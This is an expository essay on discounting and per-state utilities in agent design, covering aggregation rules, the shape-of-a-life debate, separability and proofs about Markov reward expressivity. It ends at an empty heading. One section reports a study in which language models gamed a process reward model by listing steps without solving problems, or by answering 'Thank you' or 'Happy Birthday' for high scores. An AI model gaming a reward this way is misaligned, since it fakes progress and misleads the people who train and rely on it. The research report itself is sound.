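# Discounting Future States and the Difficulty of Expressing Long-Term Goals Through Per-State Utilities

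## States, runs and what a utility is assigned to

Discounting means giving later outcomes less weight when adding up good and bad outcomes over time. Economists use it to describe how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, and computer scientists use it to set how much the future matters to an agent. An agent here is a computer system that acts on its own in an environment to meet goals people have delegated to it.

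A simple way to delegate a goal to an agent is to give every state of the world a number, high for good states and low for bad ones, and let the agent bring about states with high numbers. In the textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (second edition, 2009), Michael Wooldridge objects that a long-term view is hard to specify this way, and mentions discounting as one possible remedy.

### Agents, states and runs

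A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An action is something the agent can do that may change the state. *COMP310 MultiAgent Systems* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, illustrates both with a grid four cells wide and three cells high. A wall fills one cell, and the state is which of the other eleven the agent is in. The actions are moves up, down, left and right. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right cell has a utility of +1, the cell below it has −1, and every other cell has −0.04. Entering the +1 or −1 cell ends the game.

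A run is the sequence of states and actions from the start, written e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, e₂, …, where each e is a state and each α is an action. If the agent moves up twice and then right three times, it enters four ordinary cells and then the +1 cell, and their utilities add up to 4 × (−0.04) + 1 = 0.84. No other run has a higher total, because each extra step subtracts another 0.04.

So far every move works. In the next version in Wooldridge and Payne's slides, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. An agent that executes the same five moves regardless of where it lands reaches the +1 cell if all five succeed, which has probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. It also gets there if the first four moves slip in the directions that take it round the other side of the wall and the last move succeeds, which adds 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008. The total is 0.32776,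 about one chance in three.

The agent can do much better with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may be in, because if an action goes wrong it can choose again from the resulting state. Some policies depend only on the present state. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn the heating off when the temperature is right and on otherwise. Other policies depend on the whole history.

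The grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and per-state utilities in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent is equally likely to slip from a given cell whatever route it took there. Wooldridge's scheme is more general because the environment's response can depend on the entire run so far.

Once chance comes in, a designer has to compare agents by what they achieve on average. The expected utility of an agent is the utility of each run it might produce, multiplied by the probability of that run and summed over all of them:

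EU(Ag, Env) = Σ u(r) · P(r | Ag, Env)

Here Ag is the agent, Env is the environment, r is a run and u(r) is its utility. The blind agent on the slippery grid has an expected utility of 0.32776 if a run has utility 1 when the agent reaches the +1 cell in five moves and 0 otherwise.

The agent with the highest expected utility is the optimal one, though it may do worse than another agent in most runs. Wooldridge and colleagues give an example in which one agent gets 8 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.6, while a second gets 70 with probability 0.1, 9 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7. The first agent's expected utility is 9.8 and the second's is 15.8, so the second is optimal. Its advantage comes entirely from the 10% chance of getting 70, and if the two agents ran side by side and independently, it would come out behind in 54% of the rounds.

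### Two places to put the numbers

Designers could avoid utilities by writing a program that specifies what the agent should do. According to *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024), course notes that follow Wooldridge's textbook, this leaves no uncertainty about what the agent will do, but the designer has to work out in advance exactly how to carry out the task, and the agent cannot respond properly to circumstances the designer did not foresee. A utility specifies what counts as success and leaves the method open.

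Wooldridge describes two kinds of task specification built on utilities. One puts the numbers on states:

u: E → ℝ

E is the set of states and ℝ the set of real numbers, so the function u gives every state a number. The other puts the numbers on runs:

u: R → ℝ

R is the set of runs, and u now gives a number to a whole sequence of states and actions. (Runs in this scheme are finite. Endless ones raise difficulties of their own.)

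Assigning utilities to states takes far fewer numbers than assigning them to runs. The grid needs only eleven state utilities. For runs of five moves alone, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of actions, and on the slippery floor each sequence can produce many different runs. In practice, a designer has to define the utility of a run with a formula because there are too many runs to list.

But a utility on states is also an incomplete instruction. The agent produces a run, so the designer still needs an aggregation rule, which turns the utilities of the states on a run into one value for the run. Wooldridge offers the minimum, maximum, sum and average as candidates, and the grid used the sum. Once the designer has picked a rule, any utility on states yields a utility on runs. It is much less clear that the designer can start from a desired ranking of runs and find state utilities that produce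 it.

Wooldridge's own example of a run utility comes from the Tileworld, a simulated environment that Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built for testing agent designs. It is a grid with tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent pushes tiles into holes, and the holes appear at random and disappear again after a time. An agent that is halfway to a hole may see it vanish, or may see a new hole open up right beside it, and a good agent changes course. Wooldridge gives a run r the utility

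u(r) = F(r) / H(r)

where F(r) counts the holes that the agent fills during the run and H(r) counts all the holes that open up in it. The utility is 1 if the agent fills every hole and 0 if it fills none.

Suppose ten holes appear in run A and the agent fills eight, so the utility is 8/10 = 0.8. In run B forty holes appear and the agent fills twenty, so the utility is 20/40 = 0.5. Run A ranks higher even though the agent filled two and a half times as many holes in run B. That seems sensible if the aim is to judge the agent and not its luck, since run B offered four times as many opportunities.

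Suppose a designer tries the obvious utility on states, which gives one point whenever a hole has just been filled, and sums the points over the run. Run A gets 8 and run B gets 20, so B now ranks above A, reversing their order under the ratio. Under the ratio, the value of a filled hole depends on the rest of the run. One more would add 0.1 to run A but only 0.025 to run B, and nobody can know how much it will add when the tile drops in, because that depends on how many holes are still to appear. The example shows that the obvious utility fails, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer one.

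According to Leuştean, experimenters run the Tileworld for a fixed number of time steps, count the holes that the agent fills, and average over many runs. The count and the ratio give the same ranking if the same number of holes appears in every run, but their rankings can differ if that number varies, as they do for runs A and B.

### The objection and the suggested remedy

In *Intelligent Agents*, the slides for the second chapter of the textbook, Wooldridge objects that it is "difficult to specify a long term view when assigning utilities to individual states". He suggests in brackets that one possibility is to discount later states, then turns to assigning utilities to runs, which he considers an inherently long-term approach.

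Other teachers have handled the passage differently. The Liverpool slides give the discount more prominence and add that reinforcement learning works this way. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the field's term for per-state utilities. Leuştean keeps the objection, leaves out the discount, and recommends run utilities for agents that must operate independently over long periods. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) leave out both in *Multiagent Systems*, their University of Freiburg lecture slides, and simply present run utilities as the better idea. None of these versions names a goal that utilities on states fail to capture, so it is hard to tell how strong an objection Wooldridge had in mind.

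Discounting is one more aggregation rule, to set beside the four on Wooldridge's list. The value of a run is the discounted sum

V(r) = u(e₀) + γ·u(e₁) + γ²·u(e₂) + … = Σ γᵗ·u(eₜ)

where t counts the steps from the start and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the +1 that the agent reaches on its fifth move in the grid counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Some courses build the discount into the problem from the outset: a Texas A&M University lecture, also called *Intelligent Agents*, introduces MDPs with long-term discounted reward as the thing to maximise.

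Discounting is a little odd as a remedy for the lack of a long-term view, because it makes the distant future count for less than it does in a plain sum. It lengthens the agent's view only compared with that of an agent that ignores the future altogether. Whether it helps therefore depends on what the original problem was, and the objection can mean at least three things.

The complaint might be about short-sightedness. An agent told to bring about high-utility states could look one step ahead and move to the best neighbouring cell. In the grid, this gives the agent no direction towards the +1, because every cell within reach of the start has the same utility of −0.04. An agent that compares whole runs by their sums goes straight to the goal with the same eleven utilities. The first agent therefore fails because of its method of choosing, which a task specification doesn't settle. Leuştean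 makes the related point that the definition of the optimal agent gives no clue about how to build one.

A much stronger complaint is that for some goals no suitable numbers exist. Whatever utilities the designer assigns to states, the aggregation rule ranks some pair of runs in the wrong order. The Tileworld ratio is an obvious candidate for such a goal. The claim is mathematical and can be proved or refuted for a given goal, rule and description of the states. Where it holds, more care and computing power do not help, and the designer has to change the rule, put more information into the states, or assign utilities to runs instead.

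Alternatively, the right numbers may exist but be hard for people to find. In the grid, for example, the penalty of 0.04 per ordinary cell is meant to make the agent hurry. If the penalty is raised to 3 and moves remain reliable, the run with the highest plain sum goes straight to the −1 cell. That run passes through three ordinary cells and totals −10, while the shortest run to the +1 totals −11. The preference switches once the penalty exceeds 2, which few people would guess by looking at the grid. In his slides, Wooldridge quotes the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman's question "Where do the numbers come from?" and adds that people do not think in terms of utilities and so find it hard to specify tasks with them. He raises this objection to utility-based approaches in general, after introducing utilities on runs. If this is the real difficulty, assigning utilities to runs instead of states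 may not remove it, and a discount factor is one more number to choose.

The sections that follow test each of these complaints, since discounting could answer one of them and leave the others standing.

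## Combining state utilities into the value of a run

In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge gives four rules for combining state utilities into the value of a run: the minimum, maximum, sum and average. He does not choose between them, but the choice can matter as much as the utilities themselves.

### Four rules and four winners

Suppose a run passes through n states with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The minimum is the lowest of these numbers and the maximum is the highest. The sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, and the average is the sum divided by n. Here are four short runs with their values under each rule:

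| Run | Utilities of its states | Minimum | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Peak | 0, 9, 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Long | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Mixed | 3, 8, 7 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 6 |

Each rule ranks a different run first: Steady under the minimum, Long under the sum, Mixed under the average and Peak under the maximum. Peak ranks last under the other three rules.

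Taking the maximum of the state utilities suits a goal that the agent must reach only once, which Wooldridge calls an achievement task in his slides. If goal states have utility 1 and all others 0, the maximum is 1 exactly when the run reaches a goal state. The minimum suits a maintenance task, in which the agent must stay out of a set of bad states. If bad states have utility 0 and all others 1, the minimum is 1 exactly when the run avoids every bad state. Wooldridge introduces both kinds of task as special cases of utilities on runs, but utilities on states express them equally well once the designer has picked the right rule. In an uncertain environment, the expected value of a run is then the probability that the agent succeeds.

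Summing the state utilities suits goals where the agent should accumulate something, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, while averaging them suits goals where it should maintain a level, such as keeping a heated building comfortable.

All four rules also have characteristic failures. The sum depends on how long the run is. Long beats Steady even though each of its states is worse than each of Steady's, simply because there are more of them. Whether extra length helps or hurts depends on where the designer puts zero. If every utility in the table drops by 5, Steady totals 0 and Long totals −5, so their order reverses, although the differences between states are the same as before. If the ordinary cells of the grid paid 0.04 instead of costing it, the agent could collect more by wandering about than by ending the game. (On an endless run, the sum may not settle on any value at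 all.)

The average removes this dependence on the zero point but lets good states make up for terrible ones. A run of 10, 10, 0, 10, 10 averages 8 and ranks above a constant 7, which is wrong if 0 stands for a fatal accident. The average can also penalise continuing a run. A further state of 5 would lower Mixed's average from 6 to 5.75, so an agent that can end its own run may score higher by stopping.

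If the value of a run is the maximum of its state utilities, only the best state counts. An agent that has reached a state with utility 9, and cannot reach a better one, has no reason to care what happens next. If the value is the minimum instead, and 0 is the lowest possible utility, an agent that has been in a state with utility 0 has no reason to repair the damage, because the runs 0, 9, 9 and 0, 0, 0 have the same value.

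### Order and the effect of a discount

All four rules ignore the order of the states. The runs 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 both have a minimum of 1, a maximum of 3, a sum of 6 and an average of 2, and reordering any other run also leaves these values unchanged. A designer who cares whether a patient gets better or worse during treatment cannot express this by applying one of these rules to a daily health score.

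Discounting does make order count. With γ = 0.9:

3, 2, 1: 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61

1, 2, 3: 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23

The discount has broken the tie in favour of the declining run, in which the patient gets worse. A different discount factor doesn't help, as an exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates. Readers have to work out how someone who cares only about pleasure would rank several nine-day streams, including 1, 2, …, 9, its reverse, and a constant 5. All of them add up to 45. With γ = 0.9, the falling stream is worth 34.87, the constant one 30.63 and the rising one 26.39.

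The order is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the falling stream's running total stays ahead until the last day, when the rising stream catches up. The falling stream has accumulated 9 after one day and 17 after two, while the rising stream has accumulated 1 and 3. A discounted sum is equivalent to a weighted sum of these running totals, with positive weights, so a stream whose total is sometimes ahead and never behind must score higher. A factor above 1 reverses the preference. With γ = 1.1, the run 1, 2, 3 scores 6.83 and 3, 2, 1 scores 6.41. But such a factor always favors receiving a good later, whatever the good is and whatever came before it.

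### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Philosophers have long debated how a person's welfare at each moment determines the value of their whole life, which is the same question with welfare in place of state utility and a life in place of a run. J. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not in general the sum of the welfare in its moments.

Velleman asks the reader to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous midlife into a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has a counterpart in the other with the same level of welfare, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the rising life better. His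 argument only requires that this opinion be reasonable, because if welfare simply added up, the equal sums would already settle that neither life is better.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has five twenty-year segments at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a second has the same levels in reverse. Both total 250. If the second life ended at 12 instead of 10, the sum would rank it above the first. For anyone who prefers the rising life, discounting makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.9 per segment, the rising life scores 187.6 and the falling one 221.9.

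Velleman adds that a sum would treat a happy childhood like money in the bank, with each good year permanently raising the lowest value the life could have. Yet nobody who has read the opening chapters of a biography thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

One could try to repair the sum by giving later years more weight, as the philosopher Michael Slote had suggested. Velleman replies that people don't care about timing itself. Suppose a politician can choose to have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. The politician would start to care if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle, or that the early success would come before a collapse.

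Velleman supports a stronger claim with pairs of lives that have the same welfare at the same times. In one life, ten years of unhappy marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the couple stay together and the hard years become the foundation of their later happiness. Velleman thinks the second life may be better because its bad years were not wasted. If he is right, no rule that takes only the levels of welfare, in order, can rank the two lives correctly, "no matter how sophisticated an algorithm of discounting and weighting is applied", because the levels are the same in both.

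Defenders of the sum can question whether the numbers really are the same. The simplest reply, which Dorsey attributes to Fred Feldman, is that people usually grieve over what they have lost, so most lives that decline contain less welfare than a first count suggests. Dorsey thinks this is true but insufficient. Dorsey would still see something missing from the life of a man whose career collapsed, even if the man never thought about having once been better off.

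Dorsey replies that relations between events can affect welfare at a moment. He imagines a person who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, a major prize in American college football. Winning is good for this person, but less good than it is for a player who has trained for years. On this view, Velleman's two marriages need not be equally good day by day, so their sums can differ. Dorsey also doubts that the slope of a life matters in itself. If one person enjoys a weekly glass of wine slightly less each year and another slightly more, he sees no reason to call the second life better. He thinks an upward slope is often a sign of something else that matters, such as a project that succeeded.

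In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown objects that in the trophy example, only the past affects the present. Dorsey also needs the future to affect the present, because in cases like Velleman's, later events redeem earlier ones. Brown imagines that a year after winning, the athlete behaves so insufferably at a party that he loses all his friends. His welfare when he received the trophy might then turn out to have been much lower than it seemed, and nobody could be sure how well off a person was until the life was over. Dorsey accepts such backward effects, but Brown finds them implausible.

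Brown also presents a dilemma about the original example. If the equal sums leave out the value of relations between events, that value must be added, and the sums are no longer equal. If the sums already include it, they rank the two lives as equally good, which people were reluctant to accept.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, offer a version of the sum that needs no backward effects. They divide welfare at a moment into three parts: the value of what the moment contains on its own, its value in light of the past, and its value in light of expectations about the future. A Nobel Prize may bring little pleasure on the day if the winner is numb with surprise, but it is worth a great deal at that moment because of the years of work behind it. Actual future events do not affect a moment's welfare.

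The most promising way to keep the sum seems to be to let the value of a moment depend on everything that came before it, though this makes the sum much less informative. We could then give each moment whatever it adds to the value of the life so far, and the total would match the value of the whole life on almost any view of what makes lives good. A designer can similarly let the utility of a state depend on the past, but only if the state contains a record of it.

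### Separability

Velleman compares moments with food. A second egg roll adds less than the first, while an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. Adding up the values of moments works when the moments don't interact in these ways.

Preferences over runs are strongly separable if the ranking of two runs that differ only at certain moments never depends on what happens at the moments where they agree. Schwarz reports that Gérard Debreu proved a theorem about such preferences in 1960. If someone can rank all runs consistently and at least three moments matter, the ranking comes from adding up one number per moment exactly when it is strongly separable. The theorem needs a further technical condition when there are too many possibilities to list, even in an endless list. The scale for the numbers may differ from moment to moment.

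A discounted sum requires one more condition, which Schwarz calls stationarity. Under this condition, putting the same extra day in front of two streams never changes which one ranks higher. Separability and stationarity together imply that the value is a discounted sum, which measures every day's utility on the same scale and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each step into the future. A discounted sum is therefore one kind of separable sum, so it also cannot represent interactions between moments.

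The minimum is not separable. Raising the first utility from 3 to 5 lifts the minimum of 3, 8, 7 from 3 to 5, but leaves the minimum of 3, 0, 7 at 0. The average is separable among runs of equal length, where it ranks runs exactly as the sum does. When lengths vary, the effect of an extra state depends on the other states. For example, adding a state with utility 5 lowers the average of Mixed but raises the average of Long.

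Moments can be complements. Suppose an agent can build the western half of a bridge in the first year and the eastern half in the second. Each half costs 2, and a complete bridge is worth 10. The net value is 6 for building both halves, 0 for building neither, and −2 for building only one.

Scoring what the agent does in each year with one number cannot reproduce this ranking. The western half alone is worse than nothing, so building must score less than idling in the first year, and the same is true of the eastern half in the second year. Building in both years must then score less than idling in both, yet it is the best option. Discounting cannot help, because the argument holds whatever numbers the designer chooses for each year.

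What happens at one moment can also reduce the value of another. Schwarz's example is someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day, so the value of a glass tonight depends on whether they had one yesterday. Here he suggests including in each day's description whether the person had wine the day before. Suppose wine after a dry day is worth +1, wine after wine −1, and a dry day 0. A week with wine on days 2, 4 and 5 then scores 1, and a week with wine on days 2, 4 and 6 scores 3, although counting glasses would give 3 for both.

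The bridge has a similar solution. A complete description of the environment in the second year includes the western half if it is standing, so the designer can assign the 10 to the state in which the whole bridge stands and subtract 2 for each half when the agent builds it. Schwarz concludes more generally that when separability fails, the list may have left out something the person cares about. This gives a designer reason to check what the states record before rejecting the sum, although the sum may still be the wrong rule even with a fuller record.

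### Learning from the worst step

Steps in a mathematical argument are also complements, because one mistake can spoil an otherwise good solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) compared language models that learned from the sum of their step scores with models that learned from the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues first trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on steps that people had judged for correctness. They then had a language model write solutions to mathematical problems and used reinforcement learning to make steps with a high value more likely. In the standard method, the value of a step is the discounted sum of the scores from that step onwards. They instead used the lowest of those scores, and gave a value of zero to any step after the lowest-scoring one. They call this min-form credit assignment, where credit assignment means working out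 how much each action contributed to a result.

To put this into practice, they multiplied each score rᵢ by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then added up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the sum becomes the minimum. In a comparison on one model, T = 0.1 gave better results than T = 1 or T = 0.01, the tested value closest to a true minimum.

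One of the paper's examples shows why the rule matters. A model wrote a flawed solution in nine steps. The first three planned the work and the other six carried it out. Under an undiscounted sum, the planning steps had values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every later step had a negative value. Training on these values makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Under the min-form method with T = 1, all nine values were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, −0.32.

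The main experiments used three models from the Qwen2.5 family and about 8,000 problems. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Min-form training remained stable for over 200 steps, and its best saved version reached 49.3%. Min-form training that also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems reached 53.3%. Training that rewarded only correct final answers, using the answers to all the problems, reached 48.3%.

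By maximizing the sum, the model had learned to do what Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving". When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, for example, a model listed seven possible steps but never did the calculation. A lack of memory cannot explain this, because the state in these experiments contained the problem and every step written so far. The process reward model gave high scores to planning, so the model could get a high sum without solving the problem.

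Training on the minimum of the step scores alone also broke down, at around step 270, when the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow and gave these empty replies high scores. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with no bad steps can score well without making progress on the problem. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

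## Goals that no utility on states can express

A discounted sum of per-state utilities cannot express some goals, whatever utilities and discount factor the designer chooses. The clearest results about which goals these are come from reinforcement learning, where researchers discuss the question as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

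The results below concern Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action the agent takes there and sometimes the next state, but on nothing earlier. A utility on states is a special case of a Markov reward, so if no Markov reward can express a goal, no utility on states can either.

### What it means to express a goal

In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a goal if it makes one desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this is always possible for a policy that takes a fixed action in each state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. The desired policy then totals 0, and an agent that ever departs from it totals less. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, which is knowledge that utilities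 were supposed to make unnecessary.

Making exactly the right set of policies optimal is harder. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls such a goal a set of acceptable policies and allows two readings of it. The strict reading requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. The looser reading lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

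The most demanding sense requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Abel and colleagues motivate it with the grid from the first section. The goal of reaching the +1 cell as quickly as possible doesn't determine whether walking straight into the −1 cell is worse than staying at the start forever, though most designers would consider one worse. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex problem such as controlling a robot, so what the agent ends up doing depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same sense for the same reason in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

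### One action here, the other there

Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards cannot express some sets of acceptable policies, some rankings of policies and some rankings of runs. Their main example has two states and two actions. The agent alternates between the states whatever it does, and its task is to take a different action in each. The policy π₁₂, which takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, is therefore acceptable, as is π₂₁, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

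Because the actions have no effect on where the agent goes next, the value of a policy splits into two parts. One part, xᵢ, is the discounted sum of everything the agent earns in the first state by taking action i there. The other, yⱼ, is what it earns in the second state by taking action j. So Vᵢⱼ = xᵢ + yⱼ, and

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = x₁ + y₁ + x₂ + y₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V*, so the right-hand side is 2V*. Neither π₁₁ nor π₂₂ can have a value above V*, so both must equal V*, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too. The looser reading, in which each acceptable policy has a higher value than each unacceptable one, also fails because the right-hand side would then be larger than the left. The argument works for any γ, so changing the discount does not help. The same additive structure made it impossible to score the bridge in the last section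 one year at a time.

Abel and colleagues add that the task remains inexpressible even if the designer can choose how actions move the agent between states. In any MDP, if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every starting point. Repeating such changes leads from any policy to an optimal one without losing value. So if a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, one can get from any member of the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. But π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, so every such route between them passes through π₁₁ or π₂₂, which are outside the set.

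Another of their example tasks cannot be expressed for the same reason. An agent in a grid, whose state is its position, must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. They differ in every cell, so changing one of them in a single cell produces a policy that mixes directions, which the task forbids. According to Skalse and Abate, a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when one can list the acceptable actions for each state separately and every combination of listed actions is acceptable. If left and up are both acceptable in every cell, then going left in one cell and up in the next must be acceptable too. By the same rule, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

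Some tasks can be expressed only under the looser reading. Suppose that in the two-state example only π₂₂ is unacceptable. If the other three policies all had value V*, the equation would give π₂₂ the value V* as well, so no reward can express this task under the strict reading. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ the values 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0 at γ = 0.9, which ranks all three acceptable policies above π₂₂.

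For a given environment and task, a computer can check whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy leads the agent to visit each state and take each action there a certain (discounted) number of times, and the policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these numbers. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues combine these inequalities into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Solving it either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

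They tried this on the same four-by-three grid, with a higher chance of slipping than in the first section. They wanted the agent to follow either of two policies that are extremely cautious next to the −1 cell. The program found a reward for this task, and agents trained on it quickly learned one of the two policies. Agents trained on the usual +1 and −1 learned slightly different behaviour, so those obvious values did not suit the task.

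They also used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, by default one with four states and three actions, which has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. Fewer sets were inexpressible under the looser reading, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

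Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not confined to "manufactured corner cases". The experiment does show that for arbitrary sets of policies, but people don't choose their goals at random. The policies that achieve an ordinary goal, such as reaching a certain cell, often have a lot in common, so the share of people's actual goals that is inexpressible could be much smaller.

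### When a suitable reward exists

Some failures of this kind do not count against rewards. In another example from Abel and colleagues, one policy is acceptable and a second is not, although they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The agent does the same thing under both, so no reward can separate them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) takes this as a sign that policies are the wrong starting point. If a goal is a set of policies, the agent has little to work out, since it only has to carry out one of them.

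Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over what happens. The objects of preference are finite histories, which are runs as the agent or its designer observes them, and lotteries that assign probabilities to histories. One policy counts as better than another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories is always preferable. Bowling and colleagues then prove that a Markov reward matches the preferences if and only if these satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

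- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

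Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a run utility u such that a lottery is better if its expected u is higher. This u is enough for the first section's definition of an optimal agent. The designer can also turn u into a kind of reward by giving each step t the utility it adds to the history h before it, u(h·t) − u(h). But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history.

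The remaining axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Write t·h for the history that begins with the step t and continues with h. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t·h₁) − u(t·h₂) = γ(t) · [u(h₁) − u(h₂)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. So placing the same step in front of two histories may shrink the gap between them, but it cannot reverse the gap or open one where there was none.

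Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. Suppose one afternoon at a fair is worth 10, a dull afternoon is worth 2, and an hour in a queue is worth −1. With γ = 1, the gambles are on a fair coin:

- heads, the queue and then the fair; tails, the dull afternoon with no queue.
- heads, the queue and then the dull afternoon; tails, the fair with no queue.

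Both gambles offer an even chance of each afternoon and an even chance of queueing, and differ only in which afternoon the queue delays. The axiom requires indifference between them, and without discounting both are worth 5.5. With γ = 0.5, an afternoon after the queue is worth half as much, so the axiom makes heads twice as likely as tails to compensate. The first gamble is then worth ⅔ × (−1 + 5) + ⅓ × 2 = 10/3, and the second ⅔ × (−1 + 1) + ⅓ × 10 = 10/3.

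The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents them for some u that gives the empty history a utility of 0 and obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. Here r is a Markov reward. Deriving this rule from the axioms takes one line. Let h₂ be the empty history and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own, and the gap equation becomes u(t·h₁) − r(t) = γ(t) · u(h₁). In the other direction, subtracting the rule for h₂ from the rule for h₁ cancels r(t) and leaves the gap equation. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

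Applying the rule repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃)

This is the discounted sum if γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, and the plain sum if it is always 1. The theorem lets the discount vary from step to step because some preferences satisfy the axioms but don't fit any constant rate. Whether to discount is therefore already part of the preferences, so a designer who picks γ for convenience may change the goal.

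*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an earlier version of the fifth axiom that is easier to remember. Preferences are memoryless if putting the same step in front of two lotteries never changes which one is better. This extends the stationarity condition from the last section to lotteries. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can be any non-negative number.

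It isn't hard to find a reasonable goal that breaks it. Suppose a relief agent makes two trips, each to either a northern or a southern village, and the goal is that both villages receive supplies. A run has utility 1 if they do and 0 if not. Expected utility is then the probability of success, so the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. Taken alone, a trip north and a trip south are equally good, since each leaves one village without supplies. Put a trip north in front of both, and going south becomes better. Put a trip south in front, and going north becomes better. No value of γ(t) turns a gap of zero into a preference, so no Markov reward on trips expresses the goal. Partial credit for supplying one village doesn't help, because the two single trips remain equally good. (If the state recorded earlier deliveries, a reward could use the record, though enlarging the state has costs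 of its own.)

The Tileworld ratio from the first section, holes filled divided by holes that appeared, also cannot be expressed as a discounted or plain sum of utilities on states, unless the state keeps count of the holes. A run in which one hole appears and the agent misses it has a ratio of 0/1, and a run in which two appear and it misses both has a ratio of 0/2, so the runs are equally bad. Adding the same successfully filled hole to the start of each changes the ratios to 1/2 and 1/3, which makes the first run better. Under a Markov reward, the two runs would have stayed equal.

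### Several objectives, risk and the ability to return

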